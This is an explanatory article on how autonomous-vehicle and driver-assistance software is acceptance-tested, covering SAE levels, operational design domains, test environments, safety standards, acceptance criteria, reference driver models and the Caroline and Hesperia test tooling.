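# Acceptance testing of autonomous-vehicle software: how automated and driver-assistance systems are tested for safety

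## The vehicle software and the kinds of test it goes through

Acceptance testing of autonomous-vehicle software checks, before release, whether a driver-assistance or driverless system behaves safely enough for its intended use. In an acceptance test, testers judge the behaviour of the whole system, regardless of how its code works, against an acceptance criterion, a condition that the people responsible have agreed in advance. In an acceptance test of office or banking software, a tester can type something in and check what comes out. Vehicle software takes its input from cameras, radar and other sensors, acts through brakes and steering, and will meet traffic situations that nobody wrote down.

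### From a pedestrian to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. Before the car can stop, information about the pedestrian has to pass through the car's sensors, then its perception, decision and control software, and finally its actuators.

A camera might deliver 30 images a second, so up to 33 milliseconds can pass before the first image that shows the pedestrian. Perception software, now largely trained neural networks, turns the images into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. It usually waits for a few consistent images before it treats a detection as real, because a car that brakes for every brief false detection endangers the traffic behind it. Decision software then predicts where the pedestrian will go and selects a manoeuvre. Control software translates "brake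 hard" into commands for the brakes and corrects them as the car slows. The actuators, which are the parts that physically move, carry out these commands, but brake pressure takes time to build.

As a rough illustration, the camera might take 50 milliseconds, perception 100, confirming the detection another 100, the decision 50, control 20 and the brakes 180, which adds up to half a second. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car travels 6.9 metres in that time. Braking at 8 m/s², which is realistic on dry asphalt, then takes v²/2a, or 12.1 metres. The car stops after 19 metres, one metre short of the pedestrian. With an extra 0.2 seconds of delay anywhere in the chain, it hits the pedestrian at about 19 km/h.

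Errors can enter at every stage. Low sun may wash out the image. The perception software may merge the pedestrian with the van, or place them two metres too far away. The decision software may wrongly predict that the pedestrian will stop at the kerb. The control software may assume a dry road when the surface is wet. If the tyres then allow braking at only 5 m/s², the car needs about 26 metres to stop instead of 19. Each error uses up time or distance that the later stages needed, so a collision alone rarely shows which stage caused it. Some newer systems merge several stages into one trained network, so testers can no longer inspect the list of objects.

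### Driver assistance, automated driving and the SAE levels

Driver assistance, such as emergency braking or lane keeping, supports a human driver who stays responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without human supervision. In the pedestrian's case, the driver of a car with emergency braking should already be reaching for the brake pedal, and the system is a backup. An ADS can't rely on an attentive driver, so its tests have to show much more.

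Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a document that sorts driving automation into six levels. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes it. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), is dated 20 September. It replaces the 2021 edition of the same title and rewords the short description of each level.

| Level | Name in the 2021 edition | Short description in the 2026 edition, paraphrased |
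|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | No driving automation |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Support for steering or speed; the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Support for both steering and speed; the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system drives under defined conditions; a human must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
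| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system drives under defined conditions; no human driving is needed to mitigate risk |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system drives wherever and whenever a human could; no human driving is needed |

SAE cautions that these short descriptions are not the definitions, which are in the body of the document. Anyone writing a contract or a test plan should cite the definitions and state the edition. The change is recent, and regulators are still adjusting to it. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the 2026 edition among the topics for a United Nations working group that meets in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026.

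An ADS is a system at Level 3, 4 or 5. Only some driver-assistance systems have a level. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is at Level 1. Automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance also need acceptance tests, but they have no level because SAE classifies only systems that steer or control speed on a sustained basis, and these two intervene briefly.

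The levels describe the roles that the designers intended for the human and the system, not the system's quality or what either does in practice. In SAE's own example, someone who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is running is still the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system that works on nearly all roads, but its driver must watch the road throughout. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which won German approval in 2021, is a Level 3 system, though it was at first limited to 60 km/h in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway. There are no official levels in between, and the chair of the J3016 committee told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that "Level 2-Plus" does not exist. The chair also described the whole scheme as a convention that could have been drawn differently.

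For a tester, the level mainly determines what has to happen when the system can no longer handle the situation, which SAE's 2021 edition sets out in detail. At Level 1 or 2, the driver resumes the whole driving task. A Level 3 system issues a request to intervene and can keep driving for at least several seconds while the human takes over, so its tests have to cover the handover, including cases where the human responds late or never. A Level 4 or 5 system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state, by itself. Depending on the circumstances, one car may pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing, while one that has lost more functions may only be able to stop in its lane. Stopping in a live lane carries its own risks, so testers need to test the stop as much as the driving.

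### The operational design domain and the scenario

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. The limits on Drive Pilot are an example. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one mapped city centre, by day and night, in any weather except heavy snow.

The ODD limits what testers have to cover, since they do not have to show that a motorway system can handle a farm track. It also adds tests at its boundary, because the car has to detect that it is leaving the ODD, such as when a traffic jam clears or rain turns into snow, and respond in time. A narrow ODD with a vague boundary can be harder to test than a wider one whose boundary the car can measure. A limit such as "no heavy rain" is of little use until someone has specified how much rain is heavy and how the car should detect it.

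A scenario describes the roads, road users and actions in a traffic situation where engineers test the system. ISO 34501, the international vocabulary for test scenarios, defines it as a sequence of scenes, usually including the vehicle under test and its interactions. Each scene is a snapshot of the surroundings at one moment. The ODD "city streets up to 50 km/h, in daylight" covers where and when the car may drive, and a scenario adds the events: the van is parked, the car approaches at 50 km/h, and the pedestrian walks out at 5 km/h when the car is 20 metres away. If the pedestrian runs, or the car is 25 metres away, it is a different test and may have a different result.

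### Unit, integration, system and acceptance tests

Developers test the software in pieces long before they test a car with a dummy pedestrian. A unit test checks one small part. For example, it might check that the time-to-collision function returns 1.44 seconds for a distance of 20 metres and a speed of 13.9 metres per second. An integration test checks that parts work together. Perception software might report distances from the front bumper while the decision software expects them from the rear axle. Both parts would pass their unit tests, but the decision software would get distances wrong by several metres.

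System tests check the complete system against its technical specification, such as a limit of half a second between an image and the braking it triggers. Acceptance tests also run on the complete system, but they check whether it does what matters to the people who must accept it, such as avoiding a pedestrian without having braked earlier for an empty pavement. Christian Berger's 2010 work on automating acceptance tests for vehicles with sensors and actuators addressed how to make a program judge the results. In everyday use, the distinction between system and acceptance tests is loose, and one run on a track can serve as both.

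Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether a system that meets the specification is fit for its intended use. Suppose the specification requires the car to brake for pedestrians crossing at up to 8 km/h, and the car passes every test up to that speed. The car has passed verification, but it may still react too late when a teenager sprints across the road at 20 km/h. More tests against the same specification would not expose this problem, because the fault is in the specification, which doesn't cover pedestrians moving that fast.

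Developers often record sensor data on a real drive and replay it to a new version of the software. This is an open-loop test, because the software's commands don't affect the next recorded image. Replay works well for testing perception, such as whether the software finds the pedestrian in a given image, but it can be badly misleading when testing decisions. If the human driver braked during the recording, the replayed images come from a car that is slowing down, even if the new software would not have braked.

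In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what its sensors receive next. If the car drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb, the next image comes from the new position, and the system may correct the drift or make it worse. Only a closed-loop test can show which happens, and it requires either a real car or a simulator that can calculate the consequences of each command.

### Where the tests take place

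In X-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a model, the software, the hardware or the whole vehicle to a simulated environment. The other usual tests take place on tracks and public roads. The costs below are rough rankings and exclude the considerable expense of building a good simulator.

| Environment | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Relative cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop: a design model of the function in simulated traffic | Flaws in the logic, such as a braking threshold that comes too late | Coding errors; real computing delays | Lowest |
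| Software-in-the-loop: the actual code on ordinary computers | Coding errors; behaviour across thousands of scenarios; damage from an update | Timing on the car's own computer; sensor effects missing from the simulator | Very low |
| Hardware-in-the-loop: the car's computer, sometimes with real brakes or sensors, wired to a simulator | Delays, overload and lost messages; the response to a cut cable | Grip and body movement on a real road; real streets as the sensors receive them | Medium; needs a special rig and usually runs in real time |
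| Vehicle-in-the-loop: a real car on a track or rollers, with simulated road users | Real braking and steering in dangerous traffic, with no other road user at risk | The response of the sensors to real people and objects | High |
| Test track: a real car with dummy pedestrians and vehicles | The whole chain from sensor to tyre, in repeatable conditions | Dense traffic; rare situations; the unplanned behaviour of other people | High |
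| Public road: a real car in ordinary traffic | Situations that nobody planned; sensor performance in real weather | Dangerous events on demand; exact repeats; very rare events, short of enormous mileage | Highest for each informative event |

The 0.2 seconds of extra delay in the pedestrian example shows why a developer needs several kinds of test. A software-in-the-loop simulator can pause its clock while the code computes, so slow code appears to react instantly and the simulated car stops in time. The delay appears only when the code runs on the car's own computer. A track test would also catch it, but later and at a higher cost, and the team would then have to work out which stage was slow.

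No test environment in the table makes the others unnecessary. A public road is the most realistic place to test, but one of the worst places to find out how a vehicle responds when a child runs out in front of it. Simulation can repeat that event thousands of times, but the results are only as useful as the simulation is credible, meaning that there is evidence people can rely on them for a stated purpose. A developer therefore has to combine results from several environments in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

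### When something breaks, and when nothing does

Two international standards cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers functional safety, which concerns hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. A camera may fail, a memory chip may corrupt a value, or the code may contain a mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how well the people involved could control it. These ratings determine how strict the development and testing must be.

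ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses hazards that can arise even when every part works as built, because the sensors or algorithms are not good enough for the situation or the specification is incomplete. It also covers misuse that the designers could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road while a Level 2 system is engaged.

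The terms in J3016 make a similar distinction. In the 2021 edition, SAE defines a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The definition excludes momentary lapses by a Level 1 or 2 feature that stem from the limits of its design, though these can also kill a pedestrian. The distinction is less clear for trained networks. A coding mistake that makes software ignore every tenth image is plainly a fault, but a network that misses one pedestrian in ten thousand is harder to classify because nobody specified the correct output for each possible image.

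In the example of the pedestrian and the parked van, suppose first that the camera cable breaks. Engineers can prepare for this from the design documents by listing how the camera's signal can go wrong: the image can be missing, frozen, corrupted or late. They can cause each of these faults deliberately, a technique called fault injection, and they know the correct response beforehand. SAE gives the comparable case of a Level 3 system that loses a radar sensor. The system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving at reduced speed while the human prepares to take over.

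Now suppose the cable is intact, but the sun is low, the road is wet and shining, and a large umbrella hides the pedestrian's head and shoulders. The network runs exactly as built but does not recognise the pedestrian as a person. No component has failed, so there may be no warning light or error in the log. Each of the three conditions might be harmless alone, and a test of each alone would then pass. No design document lists the combination either, because it comes from the world outside the car.

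Testing more combinations of conditions helps up to a point. Ten conditions with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. At one simulated run per second, a single computer would need about 317 years to try them all, but ten thousand computers would finish in under twelve days, so a developer with enough money can test every combination. The harder problem is an eleventh condition that nobody thought to list, or an object, such as an umbrella, that the simulator draws in a way a real camera would never record.

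## Deciding how safe is safe enough

No car can avoid every collision. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 km/h needed 19 metres to stop for a pedestrian. If the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead instead of 20, the car hits them at about 29 km/h, even with every part working. Before writing a test for this case, someone has to decide whether that result counts as a failure. One engineer may argue that nobody could have stopped in time, and another that a careful driver would have passed the parked van at 30 km/h and had room to stop.

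It is best to set the acceptance criterion before there are any results, because a team that knows its results may be tempted to choose a criterion they just meet. The criterion also affects the design. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed and released its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper puts the acceptance criterion in the product definition, alongside the permitted roads and speeds, because the choice of sensors and the structure of the software depend on it.

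### The main choices

| Criterion | Condition for acceptance | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No remaining risk that is unacceptable in its context by current social, legal and ethical standards | Covers every kind of harm, including a reckless manoeuvre too rare to affect the statistics |
| Positive risk balance | Fewer injuries and deaths than human drivers cause in the same conditions | Gives engineers a number that they can divide among functions |
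| Competent and careful human driver | At least as safe as a skilled driver who is paying attention | Leaves drunk, tired and distracted drivers out of the comparison; works for a single situation |
| Limits per type of hazard | Each hazard, such as braking for no reason, stays below its own maximum rate | Gives the people who test one function a figure for that function |

Absence of unreasonable risk is the broadest of these criteria and the hardest to test, because it contains no threshold. People who accept it can still disagree about every borderline result, so regulators pair it with something more concrete. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, requires an active system to be "free of unreasonable risks" and not to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It treats a collision as preventable if a competent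 and careful human driver could have prevented it.

The newer UN rules for automated driving systems in general also use a competent human driver as the benchmark. Systems must perform at least as well as that driver, UN News (2026) reported in June. One part of the rules, UN Regulation No. 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object, according to a United Nations (2026) notice.

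Britain has debated the choice for longer than most countries. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, describes the debate. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, proposed three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When the government later proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

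The department now proposes that standard again. Officials argue that it is higher than the average driver's because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. They reject a higher standard because nobody has defined one, and because adding British requirements to the UN rules would delay vehicles that could save lives. The argument about delay holds only if vehicles that pass the proposed standard are safer than the drivers they replace, which a regulator can't assume in advance because the tests are supposed to show it.

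### From accident records to one function

A positive risk balance is first stated for a whole fleet, and a fleet-level number is of little use to someone testing a braking function. Werling and colleagues use a simplified traffic-jam system to show how to turn that number into one the tester can use. They warn that they chose the example's numbers for clarity, so the method matters more than the values.

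They begin with the injuries that human drivers cause in the same conditions. In the example, accident records show 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in an estimated 10⁹ hours of manual driving. The human rate for severe or fatal injuries is therefore (140 + 10)/10⁹, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is one in every 6.7 million hours. For deaths alone it is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The acceptance criterion is

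k × (rate with the system) < (rate with human drivers),

where k is a safety margin greater than 1. With a margin of 2, the system would have to stay below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ severe or fatal injuries per hour. The inequality has to hold separately for all injuries, for severe or fatal ones, and for deaths, so a developer can't offset a death with a large number of prevented bruises.

Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. The human collision rate needs the same exclusion, or the comparison favours the system. Both rates also have to cover the same driving conditions. A developer who restricts the operational design domain (ODD) to easier roads may therefore face a stricter target, because human drivers also crash less often there.

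The next step is to divide the permitted total among the hazards. For a hazard that arises suddenly and passes quickly, four factors give the rate of injury:

The expected rate of an injury caused by system failure in a given situation is how often the situation arises, multiplied by the probability that the system fails in it, the probability that the failure leads to a collision, and the probability that the collision causes the injury.

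In one of the examples, the car ahead steers around a vehicle stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car has to notice this obstacle, which comes into view late. In fleet data, this situation occurs once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour. A car that fails to react always collides, and one such collision in ten is fatal. A system that never reacted would therefore cause a fatal collision every 500 hours on average.

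Suppose the developer allots this hazard 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate for all causes. The permitted probability of failure is then 10⁻⁹/(0.02 × 1 × 0.1), or 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is one failure in two million encounters. This requirement applies to one function and is derived from accident records through a series of estimates that an assessor can check one at a time.

Testing the finished car against that figure would take about two million encounters without a failure, or 100 million hours of driving at one encounter per 50 hours. Werling and colleagues avoid this with a design in which camera, radar and lidar each watch for the obstacle separately, and the car brakes if at least two detect it. If the three fail independently, each may miss the obstacle about once in 2,400 encounters and the combination still meets the target. A team can check each sensor's miss rate with thousands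 of encounters.

The weak point is the assumption that the channels fail independently. If heavy spray blinds the camera and the lidar together once in 100,000 encounters, that alone is twenty times the permitted failure rate. Werling and colleagues describe their channels as only mostly independent and examine the dependence between them in a separate step.

Not every hazard needs a requirement like this. A tree falling into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead is so rare that the risk is accepted without a countermeasure. In another example, the permitted failure rate for automatic lane changes looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so the recommendation is to drop the function. Dropping a function costs little at the start of a project but becomes very expensive by the end.

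The figures also leave out ordinary programming mistakes. No widely accepted method exists for measuring software reliability statistically, so BMW's framework relies on the development and testing methods in ISO 26262 for these faults. The budget includes only the hazards on the list, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees the list is complete.

### Reference driver models

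To judge whether a car should have avoided a particular collision in a test, engineers use a reference driver model, a formula for how an attentive human would react. They need this model because they can't judge a single collision from an injury rate. They simulate the same scenario once with the automated driving system (ADS) and once with the modelled driver. If the modelled driver avoids the collision, the ADS has to avoid it too.

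Regulation 157 includes two such models as guidance, covering three motorway situations. One of these is the cut-in, in which a car from the next lane pulls in close ahead. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, set out how the "competent and careful driver" model handles it:

1. The modelled driver ignores the other car while it stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane, since all cars wander a little.
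2. Once the other car leaves that zone, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², or about 0.77 g.

Suppose a car with an ADS is travelling at 60 km/h, and a car travelling at 40 km/h pulls in ahead and holds its speed. The closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. For simplicity, assume the brakes reach full force instantly. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres (5.56 m/s × 1.15 s) before braking begins, and by another 2.0 metres while the car brakes (v²/2a, where v is the closing speed and a is the deceleration). The modelled driver therefore needs a gap of about 8.4 metres when the other car leaves its zone. At any larger gap, a collision counts as preventable, and the ADS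 must avoid it.

With the 0.6-second build-up, the required gap rises to about 10 metres. A collision that starts from a 9-metre gap is therefore a failure under the simplified calculation but excusable under the full one, so a team needs to know which version its simulator uses. The required gap also grows quickly with closing speed, reaching about 24 metres at 40 km/h under the full calculation.

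Regulation 157 requires the ADS to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, even when the gap is too small for the modelled driver. An ADS that starts braking after half a second, with the same brakes as the modelled driver, needs only about 6.4 metres. If it hits a car that cut in at 8 metres, a tester should ask what went wrong, even though the modelled driver would have hit the car too.

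The model's authority depends on whether competent and careful people drive like this. Olleja and colleagues tested it on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They removed the human driver's braking from the record and simulated the model's response instead. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a collision. The modelled driver braked in 34 cases, 27 times later than the human had, and crashed in three. Across the 34 cases, its median delay relative to the human was half a second.

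All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. The modelled driver always starts to brake 1.15 seconds after the other car leaves its zone, so a faster-moving car gets further into the lane before braking starts. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide. When it leaves its zone, its side is still 0.475 metres from the lane marking. If it drifts over at 0.5 m/s, it is 0.1 metres across the line when the modelled driver starts to brake. If it swerves at 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 metres across. A human would notice the swerve and react sooner.

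The sample somewhat overstates how well human drivers perform, because it includes only near-crashes, which the drivers avoided turning into crashes, and omits attentive drivers who braked too late. Even so, a model that crashes where real people did not does not reliably show which collisions are preventable. An ADS could perform as well as the model and still hit cars that a good driver would have avoided.

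The other model in the regulation, the fuzzy safety model, errs in the opposite direction. It predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the risk, at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent. It did not crash in any of the 38 cases, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of them, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. Because the model may already have slowed for a harmless wobble, it may avoid a crash in a later swerve that no real driver could avoid. Manufacturers would then have to meet a higher standard than the one in the regulation. Erring in this direction is safer, but it could also favour cars that brake unnecessarily and surprise the traffic behind them.

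The result also depends on how testers turn a traffic situation into numbers. One tester might describe a lane change as sideways movement at constant speed, and another as a smooth curve. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) showed that the effect of these choices on the Regulation 157 scenarios varies with the type of scenario, the driver model and the pass criterion. A test report should therefore state all three, along with how the testers described the situation.

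Waymo, the American robotaxi company, took a different approach in the model it presented in 2022. It models a sober, rested driver who never looks away, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). The driver's reaction time varies with how quickly events contradict what a driver would have expected, so the response comes sooner for a sudden swerve than for a slow drift, which could still turn out to be nothing. Olleja and colleagues similarly call for models that take the urgency of the situation into account.

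NIEON is a stricter benchmark than the average driver because it always watches the road, which no real driver does. Officials at the Department for Transport say it may resemble a careful and competent driver under some definitions. But it still reacts with human timing, so a machine with faster reactions can outperform NIEON without performing as well as it could. Waymo designed the benchmark it uses to judge its own cars, so outsiders have good reason to check the model against human data.

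Reaction models are also limited because they start when the conflict starts and take the approach speed as given. In the example of the pedestrian behind the van, with the car travelling at 50 km/h and 15 metres away, any such model would classify the collision as unpreventable without assessing whether the car should have slowed beside the van. Regulation 157 addresses this separately by requiring anticipatory behaviour, which testers have to judge by other means.

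### Where the criteria fall short

The best-known objection to a positive risk balance is that an average can hide harm to one group. Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians, and automated cars driving the same distance seriously injure 30 of each. The total falls from 100 to 60, but the risk to pedestrians rises by half. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, accept a positive risk balance as one requirement, but add that developers must limit the transfer of risk to vulnerable people and that the computer must not drive negligently. In their view, a car that runs a red light has failed even if its fleet has an excellent record.

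A developer can answer the point about groups by applying the inequality to each group, but this requires more data. Pedestrians account for a fifth of the human-caused injuries in this example, so an equally precise estimate for them takes about five times as much driving. Under the draft British principles, developers should instead avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", a standard with no numerical threshold. The overall average may be good enough for a motorway traffic-jam system, which rarely encounters pedestrians, but it isn't good enough for a city robotaxi.

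Human crash data are also incomplete, and errors in them can make the target too strict or too lenient. In the BMW example, if the records missed a quarter of the severe injuries, the true human rate would be nearly 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the target would be stricter than necessary. If people had spent 2 × 10⁹ hours in traffic jams instead of the estimated 10⁹, the true rate would be half as high, and a system that only just met the target would injure twice as many people as human drivers do. A safety margin of 2 would only just offset that error. Counts also vary by chance, so a count of ten deaths is compatible with a long-run average anywhere between about 5 and 18.

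The Department for Transport cites problems of this kind as a reason for not setting a numerical target. Some British police forces have had trouble recording collisions. This hardly affects national trends but makes local comparisons unreliable, which matters because a robotaxi service usually starts in one city. Early fleets are also too small to yield statistically significant results, and crash counts arrive only after the decision to let the vehicles onto the road. A company can still set a numerical target internally, since its engineers need one to design the system, but a regulator should treat the number as an estimate with a wide margin of error.

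"Competent and careful" avoids much of the trouble with crash statistics, but it has no single measure. Members of the public in British workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous and explained it through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed. The British draft also describes behaviour, in ten principles that include adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark for automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. An examiner would notice the speed past the parked van, which a reaction model would not capture. But judgements of behaviour are harder to automate, and they are of little use in assessing a failure that occurs once in two million encounters.

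The industry replies that one measure could never suit every vehicle. techUK, a British technology trade association, says so outright and prefers the UN approach, in which manufacturers define and demonstrate how their vehicle meets the standard for a given deployment. In 2026 a proposed text for the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* of UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle rules, set out this approach in more detail. It treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator. Under the proposal, manufacturers may use reference drivers, assessments of behaviour or a combination, and no option is presumed better than the others. They should explain how they determined and applied the concept, take national differences into account, and select and interpret any data on human drivers appropriately.

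This guidance is not yet final. GlobalAutoRegs lists a version of the wider document dated 13 November 2026, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) is due for possible adoption in March 2027. The guidance's flexibility is sensible for vehicles as different as a motorway assistant and a city robotaxi, but it also lets a manufacturer choose a benchmark that its system already meets. The main protection against this is the manufacturer's duty to explain its choice, which works only if assessors ask what the result would have been under another benchmark. This is easy to check for the cut-in, because a manufacturer can run the same scenarios against both UN models and account for every case in which the results differ.

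## Turning requirements into automated acceptance tests

To turn a requirement such as "the car must pass a parked vehicle safely" into an automated test, someone has to describe a road with a parked vehicle on it, run the driving software in that situation, and write a validator, a program that automatically checks whether the run passed. Christian Berger and his colleagues did this for a driverless car that raced in 2007. He then rebuilt the tools for his doctoral dissertation, and industry standards now cover part of what he had to invent.

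### Caroline's story cards and virtual test drives

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the 2007 Urban Challenge on a former air base in Victorville, California. Driverless cars had to handle junctions, parking, blocked roads and moving traffic while obeying traffic rules. Of more than 85 entrants, 11 reached the final. One of them was Caroline, a Volkswagen Passat estate that a team at the Technical University of Braunschweig had converted.

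The team took its requirements from DARPA's documents. In *Engineering Autonomous Driving Software*, Berger and Rumpe (2014) describe these requirements as fairly stable but vague, leaving much open about weather, road shapes and traffic. In each short round of development, the team picked a group of related requirements and wrote a one-page story card describing one situation. The card gave a place, a date, the car's expected behaviour and a picture of the site. Below that, the developers broke the behaviour down into requirements for each software module, with columns for who was responsible and progress.

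The team wrote the test before the code, an approach it called "simulate first":

1. Developers drew the road in the file format that DARPA used for its own maps, which lists lanes, junctions, stop signs and parking spots.
2. They added obstacles and other cars, each moving car with a route of its own.
3. They checked whether a validator already existed for every condition on the card, and wrote any that were missing.
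4. They added the new tests to the existing ones and ran them all. The old tests should pass and the new ones should fail.
5. They wrote the driving function in small steps until the new tests passed too, and then planned the same drive for the real car.

The new test should fail in step 4 because no one has written the function yet. If it passes, it can't be testing that function.

Basarke, Berger and Rumpe (2014) explain how a validator worked in *Software & Systems Engineering Process and Tools*, a reissue of a 2007 article. The simulator moved Caroline and every other object forward by a small time step, then called each validator before returning control to the driving software. One validator might check the distance to other objects, another whether the car had left its lane or broken the speed limit. After the drive, the simulator called a function named hasPassed(), which returned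 true or false. Such a validator checks only the moments that the simulator computes. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between checks, so it could clip the corner of an obstacle without the validator detecting it.

Most of these tests skipped perception. Instead, the simulator gave the decision software a ready-made list of objects and a grid of drivable ground. Developers could deliberately add errors by shifting objects slightly, removing them or adding GPS drift. Because the tests checked only the car's behavior, some team members could write them without knowing how the decision software worked.

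Whenever a developer submitted a change, a server fetched a clean copy of the code, compiled it, and ran the tests. Other tools looked for memory errors and measured how much of the code the tests had run. Separate servers ran the slower driving simulations. A version failed if any test failed, and developers got the results by email and on a web page. The simulator controlled the clock, so a simulated trip across a city took a few seconds, and thousands of tests could run in a night.

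A separate team tested the real car. The team received a new release about once a week and compared the car's behaviour with traffic law, DARPA's rules and the story cards. One command set all seven computers in the car to the same software version, so the testers knew exactly which version they were driving. When the testers found a fault, the developers added a virtual test that reproduced it before changing the code.

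The real tests were slow because each needed several cars and people. Berger and Rumpe estimated that a single junction test took about 15 minutes or more, including setup and checking the result. Basarke and colleagues had earlier estimated roughly five minutes. At a crossroads, Caroline can go three ways, and each of the other three arms can be empty or hold a car that also goes one of three ways. That makes 3 × 4³, or 192 combinations, which would take 48 hours to test at 15 minutes each and still take 16 hours at five. Those totals cover only one junction with one set of speeds and timings. The team therefore tested many junction situations only in the simulator.

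### What went wrong at the race

Several of Caroline's faults appeared only in Victorville. According to *Caroline* (2014), the team's own account, barriers along the course narrowed the lane during the first qualifying run. Caroline took them for stationary obstacles and drove into the opposite lane to overtake them. The team found the cause by analysing the run in its simulator, which could reproduce the mistake once somebody knew to include the barriers. On the next attempt, Caroline turned off course at a corner where concrete met tar, because it was steering towards ground of a similar colour. A test that starts from a ready-made list of objects and a ready-made grid can't reveal that kind of fault.

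Caroline's next fault was waiting too long to merge into traffic, and the judges asked for bolder driving. The team changed some parameters, and on the following run Caroline drove briskly but failed to give way to oncoming cars. After another change it completed about eight clean rounds. Simulated tests for maximum waiting time and right of way, run together after each change, might have caught the failure to give way before the car drove again, if the simulated gaps in traffic resembled the real ones.

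In the final, Caroline tried to drive around a car standing in a traffic jam and got stuck on a bank of earth after 2.5 kilometres. Later it failed to give way to Talos, MIT's car, and nobody could tell why from the logs. The two cars met again in an open area and collided, which ended Caroline's race after 16.4 kilometres. Nobody established who was at fault, partly because Caroline had not recorded enough detail. An automated test needs to record that detail too, since a "failed" result is not much help to a developer who can't see what input the software had received at that moment.

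The simulator did not account for who was to blame in a collision. Basarke and colleagues explain that Caroline was programmed to stop early whenever another vehicle was on a collision course, so that the other vehicle would always be responsible. An acceptance test should check whether Caroline actually stopped early.

### Hesperia, step by step

Nobody could test the whole chain of software until the sensors were on the car, calibrated and producing data. In *Automating Acceptance Tests for Sensor- and Actuator-based Systems*, Berger (2010) addressed this problem with Hesperia, software that generates the sensor data from a formal description of the car's surroundings.

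A test starts with a scenario, described in a scenario language that Caroline's tools had lacked. Berger and Rumpe described the language in *Hesperia* in 2009. It has 36 kinds of static element, such as roads, lanes and buildings, and 20 kinds of dynamic element, such as vehicles and their behaviour. Testers could write a scenario as text or draw it in an editor. A simulated vehicle follows a route and can set off immediately, when another vehicle moves, or when a vehicle enters a marked area.

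The condition that starts another car moving can determine whether the tested car encounters it. Suppose the crossing car in a junction test always sets off after five seconds. With a new version of the software, the tested car may approach more slowly, arrive after the crossing car has gone, and pass the test without meeting any traffic. If the crossing car instead sets off when the tested car is 30 metres from the junction, arriving late no longer avoids the encounter.

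Hesperia divides the driving software into perception, decision and action. A virtualization layer replaces the parts of the real world that a test leaves out. It takes the software's commands, calculates how the vehicle would move, and returns new input. That input is a list of objects when the test covers the decision software, but it has to be raw sensor data when the test covers the whole chain. In *Rapid Integration and Calibration of New Sensors*, Biermeyer, Templeton and colleagues (2010) combined Hesperia with a robotics toolkit from Berkeley. They describe input for the action software as simple to generate, input for the decision software as manageable, and raw sensor data as complex.

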